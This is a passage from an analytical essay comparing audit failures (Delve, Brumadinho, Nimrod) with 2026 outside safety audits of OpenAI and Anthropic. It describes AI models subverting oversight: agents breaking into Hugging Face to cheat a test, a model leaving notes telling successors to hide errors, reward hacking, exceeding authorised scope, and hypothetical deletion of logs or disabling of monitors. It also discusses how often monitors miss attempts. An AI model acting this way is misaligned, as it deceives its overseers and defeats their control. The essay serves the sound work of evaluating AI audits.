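The AICPA, the accountants' professional body, has responded to the general problem but has not ruled on Delve. In February 2026, a month before DeepDelver's post, Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of 'Fast and Easy' Threaten SOC Credibility* (2026) warned that auditors who get clients through a software platform may lose their independence if the platform promises those clients a good result. In April, the journal's *SOC Engagements* (2026) added that auditors can also lose their independence if an agreement with a platform limits their ability to set the scope, obtain evidence or report deficiencies.

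The AICPA then changed its advice to peer reviewers, who check the work of other audit firms. According to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026), audits with identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests violate professional standards. Reading a single report often won't reveal the duplication, so reviewers who see warning signs may select about five reports from different partners at the firm and compare them, which seems like the right remedy.

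Buyers could also have done more. DeepDelver admits that their company adopted security policies it knew to be false because it had no time to rewrite them. Some of its customers accepted the SOC 2 report without reading it. Others asked for evidence, such as the results of a penetration test (a simulated attack) that had never taken place, and the company lost several deals.

IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) recommends that companies pick five to ten of their own security claims at random and check that the evidence exists. A buyer could ask for the same check. DeepDelver says that more than half of the measures on the company's public security page didn't exist. If this is right, five random checks would have exposed at least one false claim about 97% of the time.

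### The dam at Brumadinho

If DeepDelver is right, Delve's auditors had no real evidence to judge. The auditors of a mining dam at Brumadinho, Brazil, had evidence and, according to prosecutors, understood it. The dam held waste from an iron-ore mine owned by Vale, one of the world's largest mining companies. It collapsed on 25 January 2019 and killed 270 people. The Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, a German certification company, had declared the dam stable in June and September 2018.

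Vale had raised the dam in stages, each resting partly on the waste behind the previous one. Such a dam can fail by liquefaction, in which wet waste suddenly loses its strength and flows like a liquid. Engineers express stability as a factor of safety, the dam's strength divided by the load on it. At a factor of 1, the dam is about to fail. For the conditions relevant to liquefaction, TÜV SÜD's engineers calculated a factor of about 1.09. Experts advising Vale had recommended at least 1.3, but the engineers accepted a threshold of 1.05 and certified the dam as stable.

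A factor of 1.09 means the dam should stand if the calculation is right. The recommended minimum is higher because nobody can measure the strength of the waste exactly. At a factor of 1.3, a dam stands even if its material is 23% weaker than the engineers think. At 1.09 the margin is only 8%, and at 1.05 it is 5%. The engineers had learned nothing new about the dam when they lowered the threshold and passed it.

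Prosecutors rely heavily on a May 2018 email in which a TÜV SÜD engineer told colleagues that the dam was likely to fall short and that, strictly speaking, they couldn't sign. He expected Vale to put heavy pressure on them, as always, and ask whether they would sign anyway. After the collapse, he told police that he had felt pressured by Vale. Prosecutors also allege that Vale had replaced another consultancy that refused to certify the dam, and that TÜV SÜD wanted to protect its other contracts with the company. TÜV SÜD maintains that its declarations complied with Brazilian rules.

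These allegations fit the results from Gujarat, where the plants also chose and paid their auditors. But an email about pressure doesn't prove that the engineers signed because of it. They may have persuaded themselves that 1.05 was enough. The dam's condition gave them little reason to doubt it, since an expert panel appointed by Vale's lawyers later found no apparent signs of distress before the collapse. That made the calculation one of the few warnings available, and the choice of threshold especially important.

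Six years after the collapse, no court had convicted anyone. State prosecutors charged 16 people with homicide in January 2020, 11 from Vale and five from TÜV SÜD, and the case later moved to the federal courts. In March 2024, a federal appeals court removed Vale's former chief executive from the case, and prosecutors appealed.

In 2021, Vale agreed to pay 37.7 billion reais, then about $7 billion, in reparations. In 2023, it agreed to pay $55.9 million to settle the American securities regulator's accusation that it had misled investors about the safety of its dams. Neither settlement established whether the engineers signed against their own judgement.

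### The Nimrod safety case

An audit can fail even when no one suppresses a known doubt, as the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft shows. On 2 September 2006, the Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably escaped and reached a hot-air pipe. The design had contained this danger for decades.

The Nimrod aircraft had a safety case, which is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, prepared it for the Ministry of Defence between 2001 and 2005, with the technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave called it a "lamentable job from start to finish". He concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft.

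Haddon-Cave's main explanation was that nearly everybody involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for more than 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this belief. When BAE Systems presented the work as finished, about 40% of the hazards on its list were still marked "open" and another 30% were unclassified. According to Haddon-Cave, the company didn't tell its customer how many hazards were open or unclassified. QinetiQ, whose job was to check the work, gave its support without reading the reports properly.

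Thirty years of flying were real evidence of how safe the Nimrod had been, but by 2006 the fleet was older and refuelled in the air more often, so the record was a poorer guide to the next flight. After a hot-air pipe burst on another Nimrod in 2004, someone should have asked what else those pipes could set off. The safety case was the best opportunity to ask, but the people writing it were looking for reasons to call the aircraft safe.

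Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that safety cases in general have this weakness. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she points out that people who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't, a tendency called confirmation bias. She would instead have analysts show how the system could cause an accident. An analyst doing that would have started from the Nimrod's fuel and hot-air pipes and asked how the fuel could reach the pipes.

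The psychology is persuasive, but one bad safety case can't show that safety cases produce more bias than the alternatives. An engineer who works through a checklist can also assume that the aircraft is safe, and critics of a written argument at least have something specific to attack.

### Safety cases that list their defeaters

Defenders of safety cases answer Leveson by making the search for objections part of the document. A defeater is a fact or doubt that, if it holds, breaks a step in the argument. Whoever writes the safety case lists every defeater they can find, says how they dealt with each one, and marks any they haven't resolved as open.

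Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) apply this approach to advanced AI in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*. They imagine a company, RobotCorp, that makes robots to work alongside people and wants an AI agent to write some of the robots' code. They consider the danger of scheming, in which the agent secretly pursues its own aims. While developing the safety case, they withdrew an inherited justification for the part of the argument about overseeing the agent's code. They also raised three challenges about timing to the claim that the agent could be taken down. The table shows how a company could record those challenges, with answers and statuses invented here for illustration.

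| Defeater | Answer | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The agent could do harm between detection and response | New code waits 24 hours before anyone can use it | Resolved |
| The agent could become more capable during the period the claim covers | None yet | Open |
| Taking down the agent doesn't remove its code from robots already sold | A recall procedure exists, but nobody has tested it | Open |

This answers part of Leveson's criticism, because somebody now has to look for problems and write them down. But the person who lists the defeaters may want the project to go ahead, and can fill the table with doubts that are easy to resolve. An outsider with no stake in the launch would probably list harder ones.

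An open entry also doesn't by itself stop a system from being used. The Nimrod's list of hazards had many open entries, and the aircraft kept flying. RobotCorp's managers could read the table, call its two open entries acceptable risks, and launch on schedule. That might be reasonable, because every complex system has some unresolved doubts, and a company that waited until no entries were open would never launch anything.

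Barrett and colleagues found that their analysis changed the decision, the system and the safety argument in their trial. For instance, if RobotCorp, the fictional company in the trial, can't find out how quickly it could recall its robots, it could restrict the agent to software that never goes into a robot. This is encouraging, but the researchers played the roles themselves, with no customers waiting and nothing to lose by changing the plan. They say real decisions get less scrutiny partly because of pressure to move faster, which their trial couldn't reproduce.

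Barrett and colleagues also want decision-makers to show that they understand the safety case, because a polished document no longer proves that anybody does, especially if an AI wrote parts of it. Decision-makers would sign a personal statement of what they don't understand and whether it matters. They would also treat any unease as a reason to look for further defeaters. At Brumadinho, the engineer expressed his unease in a private email. If the stability declaration had required such a statement, he would have had to either disclose his doubts to the regulator or conceal them in a signed document. Barrett and colleagues have devised tests of decision-makers' understanding but haven't yet tried them on anyone.

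An open defeater can stop a launch only if the company decides beforehand which kinds of defeater block it and gives someone outside the project the job of closing them. For example, RobotCorp could commit to selling no robot with the agent's code until it has completed a practice recall within 48 hours. If the practice recall took a week, the managers could still launch, but only by breaking a written rule.

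Such a rule would have been most useful for the Nimrod, where people asked the wrong question. They asked how to document that the aircraft was safe instead of how it could catch fire. At Brumadinho, if the prosecutors are right, the engineers lacked independence. They had asked a good question and got a worrying answer, but more data wouldn't have helped as long as Vale could press them to sign. In the Delve case, if the allegations are true, the audits weren't based on evidence, because the reports contained verdicts before anyone had looked at the companies.

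## Outside audits of AI developers in 2026

In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with roughly an employee's access. Both companies had been embarrassed that summer, Anthropic by the break-ins during its tests and OpenAI when its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test (Tom's Guide, *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*).

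Both companies have since chosen evaluators, but Apollo Research, the most important one here, hadn't reported any findings by early December. For now, outsiders have to judge these audits mostly by their terms. Those terms should specify what finding would count as a failure, who decides whether the evaluator has found it, who may publish it, and what happens afterwards. A developer that controls even one of these may be able to keep a failure from becoming visible.

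### OpenAI's four evaluators

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, introduces a pilot with four organisations: METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do; Transluce, a non-profit research lab; Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models; and Apollo Research, which specialises in detecting scheming. The newsletter thezvi quotes each organisation's scope at length.

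| Evaluator | What it examines | What would be a bad result |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their own safeguards | Evidence against any of four stated claims |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed |
| Transluce | OpenAI's own alignment tests | Important behaviour that the tests don't cover or measure badly |
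| Goodfire | The internal activity of models during training | Unclear |

Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its answers. METR sets its own priorities within the chosen run and can test intermediate versions of the model. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that this is narrower than the survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed.

Goodfire's main readers will be OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to improve their models. This may well make the models safer, but it is closer to consulting than auditing because it isn't clear what claim Goodfire is supposed to judge.

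Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms of the assessment in unusual detail. Transluce's staff get six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They accept no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI must approve each person. Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models. The full version goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody outside the company's management will read the unredacted findings. The terms don't commit OpenAI to changing or delaying a model if the findings are bad.

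Zvi Mowshowitz is glad the pilot exists and considers the evaluators credible, but he points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. A company could pass all four assessments while breaking a promise about, for example, how long it tests a model before release.

### Four claims that Apollo could refute

Apollo has the clearest test of the four. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or control mechanisms. OpenAI has broken this question into four claims. For each claim, the right-hand column below gives an example of an observation that would refute it, though Apollo and OpenAI may have others in mind.

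| Claim | An observation that would refute it |
|---|---|
| Training did not incentivise subversion | The reward records show that the model consistently scored higher when it deceived a monitor |
| Strong evaluations and red-teaming do not elicit subversion | In a repeatable test, the model switches off a monitor that it was told to leave alone |
| Models have not attempted subversion during internal use | A log of ordinary work at OpenAI shows a model trying to delete the record of what it did |
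| Reasoning behind subversion would be detectable | A model gets around a safeguard, and nothing in its written reasoning gives it away |

All four claims are falsifiable, which is a big improvement on "safe", but some of their wording is still open to argument. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they may have been subverting a control, or they may have been pursuing a high score and broken controls only incidentally. On the first reading, that incident alone would refute the second claim for the models involved. Apollo and OpenAI should agree on which reading is right before Apollo finds something similar, because afterwards each will have a reason to prefer one of them.

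The word "strong" is as vague as "a sufficiently motivated attacker", so Apollo should state how much effort it spent and which planted examples of subversion its tests caught.

The claim about training is hard to refute without the reward records. UA.News' *OpenAI привлечёт шестерых исследователей Apollo для оценки безопасности ИИ* mentions an earlier OpenAI finding that GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, began leaving notes advising its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from the user. The notes look like subversion, but they don't show that training rewarded it. To establish that, an evaluator would have to compare the rewards for attempts with and without such notes. Apollo may be able to make this comparison, because it is due to receive results from reinforcement-learning runs, with whatever reasoning and rewards are available.

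The claim about internal use depends on the claim about detectability. Suppose a model tried to subvert a safeguard three times. If OpenAI's monitors catch 90% of attempts, and each attempt has an independent chance of being caught, the chance that they miss all three is 0.1%. If they catch 10%, the chance is 73%. A log with no flagged attempts is therefore strong evidence in the first case and almost none in the second. Apollo would do well to measure what share of attempts the monitors catch before drawing conclusions from the logs, for instance by having a model carry out planted acts of sabotage and counting how many the monitors flag.

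OpenAI describes the pilot's assessments as complementing its safety cases. If Apollo refuted one of the four claims, that would therefore undermine any safety case that relied on the claim. OpenAI would still decide whether to release the model.

### What Apollo may publish

Apollo plans two reports, one on training incentives and one on the other three claims. Each will include the questions that Apollo couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may then explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and the reader's ability to judge them.

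Suppose Apollo finds that a training exercise rewarded a model for deceiving its monitor, and OpenAI redacts the transcripts because they would reveal how the exercise works. Apollo could still publish its conclusion and state that OpenAI had removed the evidence. Readers would have to trust Apollo and could not check the conclusion if OpenAI disputed it, but they would at least know that the audit had found a failure.

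The rules are tighter for discussions with OpenAI employees. Apollo can't publish anything based on them unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. For example, if an engineer mentions that somebody switched off a monitor for a week, Apollo has to find the gap in the logs or ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits the conclusions.

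A rule like this makes sense because engineers can be wrong about what happened on another team. But it also filters the evidence, because OpenAI has more reason to attest to a reassuring statement than to an embarrassing one. A declined attestation should therefore make readers somewhat more suspicious. It would help if Apollo reported how many attestations it requested and how many it got.

Apollo may also never hear about the monitor. OpenAI selects the employees who can discuss confidential matters with the team, although Apollo can suggest names. If other employees approach the evaluators, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help evaluators find their blind spots, and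 that no evaluator has access to OpenAI's internal Slack. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to employees it hasn't selected, that no standards for such assessments exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

An employee with bad news might hesitate to deliver it through the employer. OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers closely involved in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during an outside collaboration. Zvi Mowshowitz, on his blog thezvi, leaves open whether the dismissals were justified but suspects that they will discourage others from talking to evaluators. The three researchers regard the pilot as a retreat from the promise of employee-like access. They know the company well but have an obvious grievance against it.

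*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside evaluators include time for the company to fix problems before the findings are published. This delay is sensible for a flaw that criminals could exploit. But if the published report describes only the repaired system, almost any developer could pass by repairing whatever the evaluator finds. The report should give the original result and the repair separately.

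### One part of one model's training

The pilot was less than three weeks old when Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, calling this a "mischaracterization" of the initial access OpenAI had intended to give. Chen was also disappointed that Apollo had tried to influence the decision while the two sides were still talking.

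Infobae, citing TechCrunch, reports that Chen said the evaluators had access to OpenAI's largest training run so far, transcripts, monitors and staff, and that Apollo could request more. Elbadil's *هل أصبحت وعود الشفافية في أوبن إيه آي مجرد حبر على ورق* (2026) adds that another OpenAI employee described the "one part" as the complete training run of a frontier model.

Meinke and Chen may both be right about the facts. The disputed reinforcement-learning stage is one part of one model's training, but it may be the most informative part OpenAI could have chosen, since that is where a model would learn that deceiving a monitor is rewarded.

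One training run isn't enough to test all four of Apollo's claims. Apollo could use the reward records to test whether that run encouraged subversion. It could also try to elicit subversion from intermediate versions of the model and see whether the reasoning was detectable. But it couldn't find out whether models had attempted subversion during internal use, because records of a training run don't cover what the model did when OpenAI's staff used it. Even a clean result on training would apply only to that run, though a reader might easily take it as a result about OpenAI's models in general.

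Nightingale argued in a memo that the access was less than OpenAI had announced and "insufficient to assess the claims scoped for Apollo's assessment", and predicted that Apollo would probably have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion. An inconclusive result seems likely for the claim about internal use if the scope stays as Meinke describes it, but is less certain for the other three claims. The talks could still change the scope.

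Infobae notes that neither side has publicly identified a request that OpenAI refused, so outsiders can't tell how far apart the two sides are. Transluce's agreement suggests a simple remedy, which is to report what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. If Apollo published a similar list, with an entry such as "logs of internal use, June to November: declined", it would mostly settle the argument over who had mischaracterised what.

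Chen may be right that Meinke went public to put pressure on OpenAI. An evaluator that can't force a company to hand anything over has few other ways to get what it needs. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo had already said the pilot's terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Apollo accepted them anyway, and the right to explain the pilot's limits in public was an essential part of the deal. That right seems to be working, since anybody can now read that Apollo considers its access too narrow, whereas readers of HireVue's audit had to sign a nondisclosure agreement.

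Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that an independent investigation wouldn't give OpenAI the final say over so much of what evaluators can examine. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but METR had set a similar standard in October, writing that outside researchers should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying the same questions.

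The pilot is still a large improvement on what came before. For the Hugging Face investigation, three outside researchers spent six days on site, or about 18 working days between them. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's. Apollo's six people will have about 500 working days, though the extra time won't help with records they aren't allowed to see.

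### Accenture inside Anthropic

On 18 September, Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture, a business partner, as its first evaluator. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work. Faculty will try to make Anthropic's models misbehave, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years.

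Anthropic describes a wider role than any of OpenAI's four evaluators has. Embedded evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's, observe models during training, speak directly to staff, and verify that the company keeps its safety commitments. If Anthropic had promised to run a certain test before every release, for example, they could check whether it did. They could also report incidents. Anthropic acknowledges that many details are undecided and that there are no standards for what evaluators may see or how they should report. It isn't yet clear what finding would count as a failure or whether Accenture could publish such a finding against Anthropic's wishes.

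Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, objects to Accenture as the evaluator, pointing out that it was already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The two companies also run a joint business group, announced in December 2025. A damning report on Claude would hurt a product that Accenture's own consultants use and recommend.

On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* lists their minimum conditions: frontier AI companies shouldn't own or govern the evaluator or do other significant business with it, and its pay shouldn't depend on its findings. Accenture doesn't meet the business condition. A fixed fee could satisfy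 the pay condition, but an evaluator that wants its contract renewed may still feel that its income depends on what it finds.

Anthropic says it chose Accenture partly because Accenture knows how businesses use AI in practice, which could help an evaluator think of failures that a research lab would miss. A company that relies on Claude also has a selfish reason to look for Claude's flaws. Anthropic agrees with its critics about the funding. It says it is paying Accenture directly because the work is urgent, and that the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources, neither of which exists yet. A central pool was one part of the reform that made pollution auditors in Gujarat more honest.

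These are decent reasons to hire Accenture to look for flaws, but weaker reasons for the public to rely on its verdict. Expertise and self-interest may help Accenture find a problem without giving it a reason to tell anyone outside Anthropic.

More evaluators would help. According to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*, Anthropic's deal with Accenture is non-exclusive, and Accenture will also work with other AI developers. Anthropic is in talks with METR, which would use its own funding. METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, but David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. The field is so small that a competent evaluator with no connection to any developer may be hard to find. Planting flaws for Accenture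 and METR to find would be a more direct check, since the public could see how many each one catches and reports.

Readers also need to know what an evaluator was asked to examine. Tom's Guide reports that METR assessed whether Claude Opus 5.5 could speed up AI research, under an unpaid agreement that let Anthropic review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. METR stated that its summary didn't assess the model's alignment, but someone who heard only that METR had evaluated the model might assume it did.

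### What happens to a developer that fails

At the end of September, leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other major developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to using independent external auditors. The Accord is voluntary, so no law punishes a developer that fails or refuses an audit under it. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that its pilot supports its commitments under the Accord. OpenAI promised to undergo independent assessments of its safety controls, so it can keep that promise whatever the assessors find.

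Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which requires annual audits from 2028. This should prevent developers from declining an audit, but requiring audits doesn't by itself penalize a bad result, as New York's law on hiring software shows.

A 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have given developers certified by an approved private body a defence in some injury lawsuits. A developer that failed to get the certificate would have gone without this defence. The defence would also have made a false pass more harmful, since it could have protected an unsafe developer from lawsuits by people it had injured. The 2025 version of California's AB 1405 required auditors to enrol with the state, but didn't settle what a developer must do after failing an audit.

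A developer can also face consequences without an audit. California sued OpenAI in November, and the attorney general alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. OpenAI can contest these allegations in court, but the court can order it to hand over records that Apollo could only request.

### Levels of assurance

"Independently audited" could describe six weeks of reading selected test results or years of unrestricted access. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, so that readers could tell from an audit's label how thorough it was. At AAL-1, an auditor examines a particular system for a limited time, while at AAL-4, verification is continuous and is meant to hold up even if the developer is trying to deceive the auditor.

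That last condition is very hard to meet. If a developer chooses the interviewees and supplies the records, it can hide that a model tried to delete its logs by leaving out the people who know and the records from that week. To guard against this, the auditor would need to obtain records that the developer can't edit, confirm that the model it tests is the one in use, and speak to employees without the developer's knowledge. OpenAI's pilot has few protections of this kind. It lasts for weeks or months, and OpenAI chooses many of the people and records, so it belongs towards the lower end of the scale, however capable the evaluators are.

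The limits of a low-level audit are no reason to dismiss it. Brundage and colleagues say that even the best current outside assessments of AI lack features that are standard in more established industries. Most developers also probably aren't planning an elaborate deception, and an ordinary audit can catch an honest mistake. A low-level audit becomes a problem when somebody uses it to support a high-level claim.

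The level also affects how long a verdict should last. The verdict of a time-limited audit, like the chatbot firm's claim, needs to state the model version it covers and an expiry date, because OpenAI may train a new model a few months after Apollo finishes its audit. Under continuous verification, the auditor could withdraw the verdict as soon as it stopped being true.

Outsiders could check safety claims more easily if they could repeat the tests, but as Vishwarupe and colleagues pointed out in May 2026, they are least able to do so for the claims with the most at stake. Transluce, for example, may publish results about released models, which anybody can already test to some extent, but not about internal-only models, which may be more capable and which nobody outside OpenAI can test. A confidential report to a board committee is better than no report, but the public can't check it. On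 the scale Vishwarupe and colleagues propose, OpenAI could use such evidence to support a qualified claim.

Two evaluators who examine the same material separately can partly make up for this. METR's assessment covers OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and Apollo may end up assessing the same one. Suppose METR finds 10 kinds of misbehaviour in it and Apollo finds 8, including 4 of METR's 10. This suggests that Apollo finds about 40% of what is there, so its 8 findings imply a total of about 20. Together the evaluators have found 14, so around 6 are probably still undiscovered. Ecologists use this method to count fish. The estimate is too low if some kinds of misbehaviour are hard for everybody to find, but it would be more informative than two separate reports of "several problems". The method works only if the evaluators don't share their findings until both have finished.

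### Results that developers didn't want

Reuters reported in September, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Cancelling a planned release is expensive, so this is good evidence that a model can fail OpenAI's internal tests. It is weaker evidence about outside audits, because OpenAI chose the tests, interpreted the results and made the decision. Outsiders also don't know how many other models did nearly as badly and were released anyway.

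Outside evaluators have also published findings that developers presumably did not welcome. The three researchers who spent six days at OpenAI documented the Hugging Face attack. NPR describes a more recent report on how much Anthropic uses AI to speed up the development of new models, which worried people in the field and led to calls for regulation. Neither report was a formal fail.

An evaluator that doesn't need the developer's permission has more freedom. The startup Gray Swan, which tests many companies' models, says it pays for its public assessments itself and keeps editorial control. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports Gray Swan's results for reward hacking, or gaming the scoring. The results clearly show that a model can do badly on the test. Across 25 scenarios, the reward hacking rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 50.9% for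 Grok 4.7 from SpaceXAI, and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Gray Swan also has a commercial connection with Nvidia that didn't obviously soften its findings. It developed 12 new safety tests with Nvidia, yet reported that one of Nvidia's models was the most vulnerable of all to prompt injection, with a 94.3% chance of compromise across 15 kinds of attack. One example can't show that such ties are harmless, but this one counts in Accenture's favour because it shows that a partner can publish bad news.

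Staying within an authorised scope and not cheating on a test are related but different, so the low score for GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't show that OpenAI has fixed the problem that held back GPT-6.1. Gray Swan can test only what developers make available, so it can't examine internal models or their training records. Embedded evaluators are meant to fill that gap, so the restrictions on them matter.

An evaluator can also decline to vouch for its own measurement, as METR did in June. It measured the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time, and then said the measurement was not robust. METR could have published the figure without that warning, and many people would have quoted it.

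### When the evaluator can't tell

If Nightingale is right, Apollo's report will contain at least one inconclusive verdict. The pilot would then have failed in one sense, since nobody would have learned whether the claim was true. But an evaluator's passes are more trustworthy when it is willing to write "we couldn't tell".

Suppose evaluators examine 200 developers, 140 safe and 60 unsafe. At half of each group, they get enough access to catch 90% of the unsafe developers, and they never fail a safe one. At the other half, they see too little to find anything.

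| Verdict | Safe developers | Unsafe developers | Share that is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass, if "we found nothing" always counts as a pass | 140 | 33 | 81% |
| Pass, if the evaluator must have had enough access | 70 | 3 | 96% |
| Inconclusive | 70 | 30 | 70% |

If evaluators pass every developer in which they find no flaws, a pass raises the probability that the developer is safe from 70% to 81%. If they report inconclusive searches separately, a pass raises it to 96%. The evaluators find the same flaws either way, and a pass is more informative in the second case only because it excludes developers they couldn't examine well enough to judge.

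In this example, an inconclusive verdict leaves the probability of safety at 70%, because safe and unsafe developers are equally likely to restrict access. In reality, a developer with something to hide has more reason to do so. If 80% of unsafe developers and 40% of safe ones restricted access, an inconclusive verdict would lower the probability to 54%. It therefore matters why the evaluator couldn't tell. If the science isn't good enough to detect a perfectly hidden objective, the verdict is not evidence about the developer. If the developer withheld the logs, the verdict is mildly bad news, and the developer can easily improve matters by handing them over.

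A company can still advertise an inconclusive verdict as a pass without saying anything false. OpenAI could write that six independent experts had spent four months inside the company and had found no evidence that its models subverted safeguards during internal use. If Apollo never saw the logs, that sentence would be true no matter how the models had behaved. A company can also claim credit before there is any verdict. When Axios asked OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, about Apollo's complaint, she said that the company had "walked the walk" on safety. Hosting the evaluators is more than most developers have done, but it doesn't show that OpenAI's models are safe, because a company with unsafe models could host them too.

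Apollo can contradict a misleading summary because it is allowed to publicly explain the limits of its audit. But a correction usually reaches fewer people than an advertisement. Future contracts could require a developer that mentions an audit to quote the verdict on each claim in full. For internal use, the verdict might read: "Apollo could not determine whether models attempted subversion, because it did not have access to the logs."
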